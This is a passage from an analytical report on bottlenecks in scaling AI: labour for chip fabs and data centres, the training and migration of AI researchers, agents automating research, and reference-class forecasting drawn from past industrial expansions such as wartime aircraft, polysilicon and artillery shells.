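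Arizona workers had built several fabs for Intel, which supports the unions' position. But a pipefitter who knows Intel's fabs may still be slow to connect machines laid out to TSMC's design, especially if the engineers giving instructions are used to Taiwanese contractors. The shortage TSMC described may have been mostly a shortage of workers experienced with its own methods.

The fab began volume production ahead of its revised date. The Taiwanese workers probably helped, but so may the agreement with the unions, and TSMC may have chosen a cautious date. Installation and ramp-up took about a year longer than at Kaohsiung, so labour problems could plausibly have delayed the project by up to a year. They probably delayed it by less than that, because TSMC also had to deal with new suppliers and unfamiliar regulations.

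TSMC also relied on Taiwan for permanent staff. In mid-2024, about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC started a local apprenticeship scheme that April with eight people and planned to add about 130 more in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2024). At 130 apprentices a year, growing from 3,500 staff to 6,000 would take about 19 years, so TSMC will have to recruit most of the additional staff in other ways.

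### Taiwan is running short too

TSMC needs people for new fabs in Taiwan and abroad at the same time, and Taiwan may have fewer to spare for the next overseas fabs. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, citing DIGITIMES, reports that the company has already deployed almost all the Taiwanese teams it can move and that hiring in Taiwan has become harder. This evidence is second-hand, and TSMC says its new fabs are on schedule.

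TSMC's workforce grew from about 51,000 in 2019 to 83,825 at the end of 2025, or 8.5% a year. Keeping up that pace will get harder as Taiwan's population ages. Births there fell from about 305,000 in 2000 to 206,000 in 2005, so about a third fewer Taiwanese will turn 22 in 2027 than did in 2022. TSMC can respond by raising pay to attract engineers from other companies, automating more of the work or recruiting abroad.

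### Finding more workers, or needing fewer

The quickest way to staff a site is to take workers from elsewhere. Over half of the firms in the contractors' survey raised hourly workers' base pay by more than they had the year before. Data-centre projects can often outbid other builders because they are more lucrative for contractors (Fortune, 2026). At Crusoe's sites in West Texas, the electrical contractor Rosendin has workers from 37 states (Bernstein, 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*).

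Developers can staff one campus within months by raising pay and bringing in travelling crews, but this adds few workers nationally in the short run. When several campuses compete for the same crews, hiring at one site can delay another. In the contractors' survey, 30% of firms that reported on the effects of data-centre projects said the projects had increased staff turnover.

Prefabrication reduces the number of people needed on site. A Rosendin subsidiary made 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure in a factory, and site crews then connected the finished units. If building those units on site would have taken 60% of the electrical labour, and a factory can build them in two-thirds of the hours, then electrical labour on site falls by up to 60%, but total electrical labour falls by only 20%. The method is still valuable because factory workers can learn a few repeated tasks much faster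 than they could train as electricians.

Better planning also saves labour. Rosendin says its electricians at Abilene rarely had to wait for equipment, because Crusoe had it on site before they needed it. If a crew normally spends a fifth of its time waiting, eliminating the wait lets the same people do 25% more work.

Training and immigration add workers. Meta has chosen Louisiana as one of four pilot locations for a training academy, and 35% of firms in the survey started or increased spending on training in the past year. Visas can bring in experienced people much sooner, although moving engineers from Taiwan to Arizona leaves fewer in Taiwan. But 16% of the surveyed firms said their subcontractors had lost workers because of US immigration enforcement.

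Contractors who train apprentices take a risk similar to that of chipmakers who build fabs. An apprentice electrician who starts in late 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031, when the boom may be over. If the boom continues, a rival can offer the new electrician more money, so the firm that paid for the training may get little benefit.

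## AI researchers and research engineers

A laboratory can hire an experienced AI researcher within weeks, but a university takes nearly six years to train a new one. AI researchers devise new methods and test them in experiments. Research engineers build and run the software for those experiments, such as the code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips. The two jobs overlap a lot, and many research engineers don't have a doctorate.

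### Hiring, converting and training

The fastest way for a laboratory to add research staff is to hire from a rival. This takes weeks or months, depending on notice periods and any non-compete clauses, but it doesn't increase the total number of researchers. Total research output may still rise a little if the researcher gets more computing power in the new job, or brings an idea that the new employer would otherwise have spent a year rediscovering.

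Laboratories also retrain people from neighbouring fields. Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers already have many of the necessary skills, and OpenAI's residency programme for such people lasts six months. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* mentions a similar move by physicists who couldn't find jobs in physics and went into finance. Retraining increases the total number of AI researchers, at the expense of the fields they leave.

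Training new people is the only route that increases the total number of scientists and engineers.

| Route | Rough time | Effect on the world's supply of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring from a rival | Weeks to months | None |
| Hiring an AI researcher from abroad | Months, if a visa is available | None |
| Converting someone from a related field | Six months to two years | Increases it, but other fields lose people |
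| Training a research engineer | Four-year degree, often plus a master's | Increases it |
| Training a researcher with a doctorate | 5.7 years after starting the doctorate | Increases it |

The doctoral figure is the US median for 2024, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in the field that year. The typical recipient was almost 31 and had finished a bachelor's degree 8.3 years earlier.

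Only some of these people become AI researchers in industry. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers North American computing departments, found that about 62% of new US doctorate holders with known jobs went into industry. If 40% of those work on AI (an assumption, though AI is the most common specialty), US universities supply companies with about 640 AI researchers a year. OpenAI alone grew by about 2,000 people in the year to mid-2025, although many of them weren't researchers.

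The number of new doctorates is rising, but not because of the AI boom. Computer-science doctorates rose by 51% between 2020 and 2025, to a record 1,351, in the 63 departments that reported every year. The Computing Research Association attributes the record to large intakes in 2020–22. A student who applied just after ChatGPT's release would have started in autumn 2023 and would finish in 2029 at the median pace. New enrolments in the same departments fell by 15% in 2025, so the number of new doctorates may fall around 2030 or 2031.

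International applications for these degrees rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones by 44%. In 2025, departments received about 47,000 applications, made about 6,000 offers and enrolled about 3,100 students. Many students apply to several departments, so these figures overstate how many miss out, but places, funding and visas still seem to be scarcer than applicants. Places are hard to add quickly because the typical department produces only 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. Companies make this harder when they hire people who would otherwise have become professors.

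### What extra research money buys first

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity:

*spending on researchers = number of researchers × average pay*

If the number of researchers can't change, extra spending can only raise their pay. If the whole industry doubles its salary budget and the supply elasticity of researchers is only 0.2, it gets 12% more researchers and pays each of them 78% more. With an elasticity of 2, which is more plausible after a decade, it gets 59% more researchers and pays each of them 26% more.

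*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) provides the best-known evidence for the low short-run figure. It compares scientists' pay, as recorded in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, with changes in federal research spending. During the defence build-up of 1980–84, that spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If a physics laboratory's salary budget had also grown by 11%, it could have employed only 4.5% more physicists at the higher pay.

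*Rerouting the pork barrel* reports that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such pay rise. A general boom in engineering pay is therefore less likely to explain the result. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high, because they count higher pay as extra research. He also argues that government funding crowds out private research, since companies that get none of the money still have to pay their scientists more.

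*Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2018) describes the supply of scientists as inelastic at first and elastic over longer periods. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studies all the significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five US agencies. It finds that more non-defence funding increases innovation and, in the long run, productivity, with implied returns of 140–210%.

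Goolsbee's argument also depends on salaries making up most research spending, whereas a leading AI laboratory probably spends more on computing than on salaries. Such a laboratory can use extra money to run more experiments even when it can't find more people, provided it can get the chips.

### How students respond to high pay

Higher pay should attract more students, but they graduate years later. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman built this delay into a "cobweb" model, in which students choose a subject based on current pay. High pay attracts a large class, which later produces more graduates than employers need. Pay then falls, the next class is small, and the shortage returns. Freeman and Salzman describe how the delay produces these cycles without further shocks to demand.

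In this invented example, 100 people graduate each year from a four-year course and start on $150,000. Every extra graduate lowers starting pay by $1,000, and every extra $1,000 of pay attracts 0.8 more students. A boom then raises what employers will pay for any given number of graduates by $36,000.

| Years after the boom starts | Students look at current pay | Students forecast pay correctly |
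|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 graduates, $186,000 | 100 graduates, $186,000 |
| 4 | 129 graduates, $157,000 | 116 graduates, $170,000 |
| 8 | 106 graduates, $180,000 | 116 graduates, $170,000 |
| 12 | 124 graduates, $162,000 | 116 graduates, $170,000 |

The right-hand column is an extreme version of the reply by Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*. They fitted a model to US data on engineers' pay, enrolment and research spending, with one equation each for employers' demand, new entrants, the stock of engineers and the earnings students expect. In an earlier version of the work, which the National Academies describe, they tested whether students look at current pay, past pay, estimated future pay or a mixture. The assumption that students look ahead fitted the data well, and enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects. If they are right, a boom should cause smaller swings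 than Freeman's model predicts.

Both models give the same number of graduates for the first four years, so a forecaster looking only that far ahead doesn't need to choose between them.

Universities can expand a subject a lot when employers clearly want more graduates. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* describes how US universities quadrupled the number of petroleum-engineering graduates between 2003 and 2013, after oil prices rose and an older generation began to retire. A fourfold rise is easier in a small field like this one. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (2023) covers many subjects and estimates that undergraduate degrees rise by about 1.3% for each 1% rise in employers' demand, and by more over longer periods. It also finds that limits at the universities reduce this response.

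Doctoral students have to forecast demand much further ahead than undergraduates. The National Academies note that students need to know when demand will fall, but that the data show this only years later. In AI, they must also judge whether laboratories will still want junior researchers in 2032. New computer-science enrolments fell at every degree level in 2025, possibly in part because of worries about automation, though visa problems probably contributed too.

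### When the US doubled its medical research budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress almost doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the increase at 76% after adjusting for general inflation, or 66% after adjusting for the costs of biomedical research, which rose faster.

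The number of researchers grew much less. Full-time senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13%, and biology postdocs, who work in senior scientists' laboratories after finishing their doctorates, increased by 18%. The NIH pays for only part of this workforce, and for equipment as well as salaries, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Much of the increase in postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had earned their doctorates outside the United States.

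It is hard to show that research output rose much either. The number of biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at a steady rate, though nobody knows how it would have changed without the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, which found that narrowly winning an NIH grant, rather than narrowly missing one, had only a small effect on how much scientists published. That study covers 1980–2000, so it mostly predates the doubling, and publication counts are a poor measure of quality.

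The harm to careers is much clearer. The budget stopped growing after 2003, and by 2007 it was 6.6% below its 2004 level in real terms, just as the people the boom had attracted were applying for their own grants.

| Main NIH research grant | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to first-time applicants | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
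| Success rate of first-time applicants | 21% | 21% | 15% |
| Success rate of experienced applicants | 35% | 35% | 24% |

Even a budget that merely levels off causes trouble of this kind. Freeman and Van Reenen use the same equation that economists use for a stock of machines:

*researchers this year = new researchers + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year*

A field of 1,000 people in which 5% leave each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To double in five years, it has to recruit about 271 a year. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to stay that size, so openings fall by 63%. If it doubles over ten years instead, it recruits about 175 a year, and openings then fall by 43%.

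Fast growth also causes more disruption. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened each year, spreading the same expansion over twice as many years halves the total disruption. They therefore recommend steady growth, though an AI company that expects to lose a race with its competitors will find that advice hard to follow.

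### AI hiring since 2022

AI pay in 2025 looked like an extreme case of Romer's identity. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that offers of that size were for a few senior people. News reports described a Meta package worth about $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher.

Such offers can make commercial sense. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes it 1% more efficient saves $100 million a year, while a $250 million package spread over four years costs $62.5 million a year. But most of these offers moved people who already worked on AI to new employers. They are weak evidence of what ordinary researchers earn, and students who choose a doctorate because of them may be overestimating their own chances of similar pay.

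Laboratories' workforces have nevertheless grown quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 3,000 by mid-2025, roughly four times as many. Laboratories don't regularly publish how many of their staff do research, so research teams may have grown faster or slower than total staff. Because the number of doctorates grew by only about half in five years, most of the extra researchers must have come from other employers or other fields.

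High pay may be drawing some AI researchers out of universities. The share of new US computing PhDs going into industry rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while the share going into academia fell from 40% to 33%. But industry's share was already 63% in 2022, so one year's change isn't strong evidence.

### Migration and the $100,000 visa fee

Temporary visa holders earned 58% of US computing doctorates in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Among 2025 US doctorate recipients whose location the survey recorded, about 93% took their first job in the United States.

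Foreign students also drove earlier expansions. Annual US doctorates in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. In Romer's figures, doctorates awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while those awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, accounting for more than two-thirds of the increase.

Recruiting people who qualified abroad is faster still. When visas are available, it can raise the number of engineers in a country within about a year, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018). This expands one country's workforce at the expense of others, and it doesn't increase the number of researchers worldwide unless the migrants get training they couldn't have had at home.

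In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee mainly affected workers who were still abroad. It generally didn't apply to people already in the United States on student visas (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*), so a laboratory could still hire a foreign student from an American university without paying it.

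The payment has fared badly in court:

- In June 2026 a federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026).
- On 18 September Trump extended it for another year anyway.
- On 30 September a second court, in California, blocked federal agencies from enforcing it. Employers therefore didn't have to pay it at that point, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), but the government was appealing against the first ruling and intended to collect the money if it won.

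The White House says requests for H-1B visas through US consulates fell by nearly 97% after a $100,000 fee took effect (Hindustan Times, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*, 2026). Much of that drop probably came from outsourcing companies requesting fewer visas for ordinary programmers. A laboratory that pays a researcher $1 million a year can easily afford the fee, but it is more than many university postdocs earn in a year.

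A separate proposal could matter more for AI. The Department of Homeland Security wants to charge $103,265 for H-1B visas that count towards the annual cap, including for applicants already in the country. The fee would apply to many foreign graduates of American universities. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of September.

### Why twice the staff don't do twice the research

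A laboratory that doubles its staff gets much less than twice the research at first, because newcomers have to learn its code and methods from people who already have work to do. Suppose 1,000 researchers take on 1,000 more. If the newcomers are half as productive for six months, and the others spend a fifth of their time helping them, total output rises by 30% in that period. (The others produce 800 people's worth of work and the newcomers 500.)

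Coordination also gets harder as a team grows. A team of 10 has 45 possible pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of 20 has 190. Managers can divide a laboratory into small teams to avoid most of these conversations, but then two teams may do the same work. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues after about a year. He wrote that he had seen about half a dozen internal libraries for similar jobs, and three or four prototypes of OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, but it still makes output grow more slowly than staff.

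Rival laboratories duplicate each other's work as well, since they keep many of their results secret. Poaching reduces this somewhat.

Researchers also have to share computing power. If a laboratory with 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers doubles its staff before more chips arrive, the average falls from 100 chips per researcher to 50, and some newcomers will spend their time waiting for experiments to run. When good candidates are scarce, employers may accept weaker ones, as the National Academies note, so the last people hired may add less than the first.

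Economists usually summarise these effects in one exponent:

*research output = A × N^λ*

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *A* covers everything else, including computing power, and *λ* is between zero and one. If *λ* were one, doubling the number of researchers would double the amount of research. If *λ* were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would multiply output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and a laboratory would need four times as many researchers to double its output. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *λ* for AI laboratories, and the 0.5 is only for illustration.

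A sudden rise in salaries could therefore increase research output only slightly across the whole industry. In the earlier pay example, doubling the salary budget brought in 12% more researchers in the short run, which would raise total research output by about 6% (1.12^0.5 = 1.06). After supply has had time to respond, there would be 59% more researchers and output would be 26% higher. A single laboratory can increase its output much more by hiring staff from others, and its output rises faster still if its computing power grows along with its staff.

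### Can AI agents fill the gap?

If AI agents could do researchers' work, a laboratory could add staff by running more copies of a program, without waiting for people to complete six years of training or get visas. Its growth would then depend much more on chips than on people. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this has begun. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

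OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These measures don't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervise the part that Claude leads. At OpenAI, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Both companies also benefit from looking close to automating research.

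Even a generous reading of the 26% gives a fairly small gain. If that share of the work took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much. Researchers would probably gain less, because they have to check what the agents produce. They could gain more if agents also speed up the work that people still lead.

Evidence from outside the laboratories suggests that AI speeds up coding much more than it speeds up finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two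 cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that judgement is harder to automate than programming.

Overall AI progress hasn't clearly accelerated in 2026 either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, began rising faster in 2024, and its top score has since risen by a steady 14 or 15 points a year. Agents may still be helping, by making up for new advances becoming harder to find. Any speedup would also take time to appear in the index, because most of the work behind the models released by September came before agents led a quarter of Anthropic's research. If agents are already speeding up research a lot, the index should start rising faster in 2027.

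For now, AI agents probably ease the shortage of research engineers more than the shortage of experienced researchers who can choose good experiments. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a laboratory gives 20% of its computing power to research agents, the agents must raise the productivity of the remaining 80% by more than 25% for the laboratory to benefit.

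## What past industrial expansions can tell a forecaster

A forecaster can predict when a factory will open by looking up how long similar projects took, since those times include delays from problems nobody foresaw. The more obvious method, estimating each stage and adding up the critical path, usually gives too early a date because it leaves those delays out.

### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this approach in 1979. The forecaster starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to guide the forecast. According to Flyvbjerg's *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), they thought that ignoring such outcomes was perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting.

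*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story Kahneman liked to tell about a forecasting failure of his own. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. When he asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but hadn't used it in his own guess. The team finished after eight years.

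Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the idea into a routine for planners:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Collect their outcomes, including the failures.
3. Place the new project in that range, near the middle by default.
4. Move it away from the middle only for stated reasons, preferably with evidence.

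Kahneman and Tversky also suggested how much weight to give the planner's own estimate:

*forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)*

Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates and actual outcomes. It is 1 if the estimates predicted the outcomes perfectly and 0 if they had no predictive value. The curriculum team guessed about 2 years, and the similar teams that finished had taken about 8.5 years on average. If *r* was 0.2, the team should have forecast 7.2 years.

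Planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated the cost at £320 million. Based on the record of similar projects, a budget of £357 million would have had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance, according to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest*.

The city later combined this line with another planned one, and the resulting tram follows most of the original route. It opened in 2014, about three years late, and cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million. London's Crossrail, which also used the method, opened three and a half years late and cost about £19 billion instead of £16 billion. A good reference class can still give a poor forecast for a single project.

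### How far large projects overrun

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner list average cost overruns for 25 types of project, after inflation. There is no category for chip fabs, but several of the others are relevant:

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
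| Buildings | 62% | 39% |
| Defence | 53% | 21% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% | 14% |
| Power transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so crews get faster as they go, and one bad panel doesn't stop the others from working. A nuclear plant is closer to a single huge machine. By this logic, a data centre made of identical halls should overrun less than a new fab, where hundreds of different machines have to work together before the fab can sell any chips.

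Cost overruns are only a rough guide to delays, because a company can spend more to finish on time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied delays directly in a 2014 paper on 245 large dams. Eight in ten were late, and construction took an average of 44% longer than planned.

Critics such as the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that the size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured against. TSMC's second Arizona fab supports their point. It is about a year late measured against the company's 2022 plan, but several months early against its 2024 plan. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate made at the decision to build, which makes sense for a forecaster who has just read an announcement and has no later estimate.

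### Four expansions compared

Forecasts of AI capacity also need to draw on past expansions of whole industries, because many factories have to expand together. The table compares four expansions, with aircraft and ships as two parts of the American build-up in the Second World War.

| Expansion | Start | Money | Output | Time to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | May 1940 | Output worth about $16 billion in 1944 | 6,028 (1940), 19,445 (1941), 47,675 (1942), 85,433 (1943), 95,272 (1944) | About 2½ years |
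| US merchant ships, mainly Liberty ships | January 1941 | About $2 million per Liberty ship | 1.1 million deadweight tons (1941), 8 million (1942), 19 million (1943), 16 million (1944) | About 2 years |
| Manhattan Project plants | December 1942 | About $2 billion for the whole project | Material for three bombs by August 1945 | None, as output started from zero |
| Polysilicon, world | About 2004 | Roughly $20 billion for new plants | 30,000 tonnes (2004), 32,000 (2005), 38,000 (2006), 50,000 (2007), 70,000 (2008), 110,000 (2009), 160,000 (2010), 240,000 (2011) | 5–6 years for the solar industry's share |
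| US 155 mm shells | 2022 | $4.5 billion by September 2025 | 14,000 a month (2022), 40,000 (mid-2024 to mid-2025), 36,000 (March 2026) | Not reached |

The aircraft figures come from the official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*, and the value of output comes from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The polysilicon figures are rounded industry estimates, and the cost is based on an assumed $100 per kilogram of annual capacity.

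### Aircraft, ships and learning by doing

Expert forecasts of industrial expansion can also be too pessimistic. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets calculated that the United States didn't have the capacity to make them, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023). But American factories made nearly twice that number in 1944 alone. Output measured by weight rose about 45-fold in four years, partly because the later planes were much bigger.

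Most of the growth came from adding people and factories. The aircraft workforce rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). The government took on much of the financial risk. Its Defense Plant Corporation owned new munitions factories and leased them to manufacturers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The government also paid most aircraft makers their costs plus a fixed fee. Manufacturers with that arrangement had little reason to worry about a glut, unlike TSMC or SK Hynix today.

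New factory space also arrived quickly. In Ilzetzki's data, spending on buildings and equipment was closely related to the floor space in use nine months later. But a new plant could take years to reach full output. Ford broke ground at Willow Run in Michigan in April 1941 and promised a bomber an hour, but the plant made only 56 bombers by the end of 1942. It reached the promised rate in 1944, about three years after construction began. TSMC's shortest estimate for a new fab to reach full output is also about three years.

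Factories also got better with practice, which economists call learning by doing. The engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that each time an aircraft maker doubled the number of planes it had made, the labour needed for the next one fell by about 20%:

*hours for plane n = hours for the first plane × n^(−0.32)*

By this rule, the 1,000th plane takes 11% as much labour as the first. Liberty ships, standardised cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand, are the other famous example. The first took 244 days to build, and by 1943 the average was about six weeks.

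Ilzetzki shows that many of these learning curves are misleading. The military gave more orders to factories that were already productive, so the factories with more experience would have been more productive even if experience had no effect. He avoids this problem by looking at changes in demand that had little to do with any factory's performance. For example, when the military wanted more bombers for strategic reasons, every bomber factory tended to get more orders.

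He finds that a 1% rise in demand increased a production line's productivity by about a third of 1%, so roughly a third of the extra output came from using labour and equipment better. Productivity rose 60–100% more in factories that were already busy. He calls this "learning by necessity" because managers in those factories had more reason to adopt production lines, subcontract work and reduce absenteeism.

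The economist Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ship yards and found that new equipment explained much of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to learning. The yards also gave up some quality for speed. Many of the ships developed cracks, and three of the 2,710 broke in half.

Ilzetzki's result suggests that TSMC will find further ways to get more from its full fabs, as it did when it converted 5 nm lines to 3 nm. But aircraft factories in 1942 had room to add shifts, and TSMC's 3 nm lines don't because they already run around the clock. Even at its peak, the typical aircraft factory used only 52% of the capacity it would have had running day and night with a full crew.

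### Paying for speed in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, shows how fast a government can build new kinds of factory when it will accept almost any amount of waste. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs. Both were ready for use within two years and eight months.

Engineers didn't know which process would work, so they built several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, construction of a huge uranium enrichment plant began before anyone could make the porous barrier it needed. The first magnets at another plant there short-circuited and had to go back to the manufacturer. The government abandoned one of the processes soon after the war.

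Extra capacity also saved the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington state. The reactor took about a year to build but shut down soon after it started, because a by-product of the reaction absorbed too many neutrons. The contractor, DuPont, had included about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling the extra channels with fuel solved the problem.

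Chipmakers can take some of these risks too, for instance by building a fab before the manufacturing process is ready. But the project only had to produce enough material for a few bombs, whatever the cost. A chipmaker that loses half its dies in the first year can't make up the loss by charging twice the market price for the rest.

### How long polysilicon took to respond

Polysilicon is the purified silicon used in solar cells and computer chips. From about 2004, German subsidies for solar power increased demand for it faster than the few established producers could build plants. Output grew by only about two-thirds in the first three years, and spot prices rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008.

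New plants then opened at about the same time. Output grew almost fivefold between 2007 and 2011, and the price fell back below $30. Chipmakers had used most of the supply in 2004, but their demand grew slowly, so the amount going to the solar industry rose from around 10,000 tonnes to over 200,000.

Of the four cases, the expansion of solar-grade silicon production was financed most like that of AI chips. Private companies took most of the risk, the plants were expensive and specialised, and customers signed long contracts to secure supply. High prices led to a huge increase in output, but only after several years, and many newcomers closed when prices fell. However, solar-grade silicon is much easier to make than a 3 nm chip.

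### The artillery shells that didn't arrive

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to make many more 155 mm artillery shells. It first aimed for 85,000 a month by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Boost 155mm Ammo Production To 85,000 Rounds Per Month*, and later for 100,000 a month by October 2025. By March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, having achieved about a quarter of the planned increase. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army had spent $4.5 billion on shell production by September 2025, so lack of money was not the obvious problem.

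The biggest failure was a $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, which was supposed to forge 30,000 shell bodies a month. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, adapted equipment designed for an older shell, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). When the plant opened in May 2024, the Army Secretary said the 100,000 goal "could slip a month or two", Janes reports. Nearly two years later, the plant had not made one shell body that met the specification. General Dynamics now plans to spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Howard Altman, 2026).

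Older plants fell short too:

| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |

These figures, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), add up to 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Delays in filling the bodies with explosive may therefore explain part of the shortfall. An Army official gave a conflicting rate of 56,000 in February 2026, according to an earlier article in Breaking Defense (2026), perhaps because he meant capacity rather than output.

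The Army now expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. But new sources for some of the shell bodies that Mesquite was supposed to make won't be available until about December 2028.

An industrial expansion can be delayed for years even when the product is simple and familiar. A 155 mm shell is a forged steel case filled with explosive, and American factories have made such shells for a century, but the Army still lost years because one plant tried to adapt the wrong machines.

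### How closely these cases resemble AI chips

| | Aircraft and ships | Manhattan Project | Polysilicon | Shells | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could firms convert existing plants? | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Tried, with poor results | Only between similar processes |
| Did the state place the orders? | Yes | Yes | No, but it subsidised solar power | Yes | Rarely |
| Did output depend on single suppliers? | In places, such as aluminium | In places | On a few producers at first | One firm runs three of four body plants | Yes, above all ASML |
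| Precision | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Extreme |
| Tolerance of waste | High | Very high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Spare labour | Plenty until late 1941 | Little | Plenty in China | Little | Little |

The wartime expansions had advantages that AI companies lack. In early 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, which freed workers, steel and factory space almost at once. AI companies can only outbid other chip buyers, and they have little left to gain that way. Wartime training was also faster, since a car worker could learn to rivet a wing in weeks, while a fab technician takes a year or two to train.

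Chip production has some advantages over these past cases. TSMC has spent decades building fabs, while most wartime aircraft makers were young companies that had previously built planes almost by hand. A better chip design can also increase computing power without any new machines. Polysilicon seems the best guide to how private suppliers respond to high prices. Shell production seems the best guide to what can go wrong at a single plant. The wartime cases are more useful as an upper limit on how fast production can grow.

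### Why famous successes mislead

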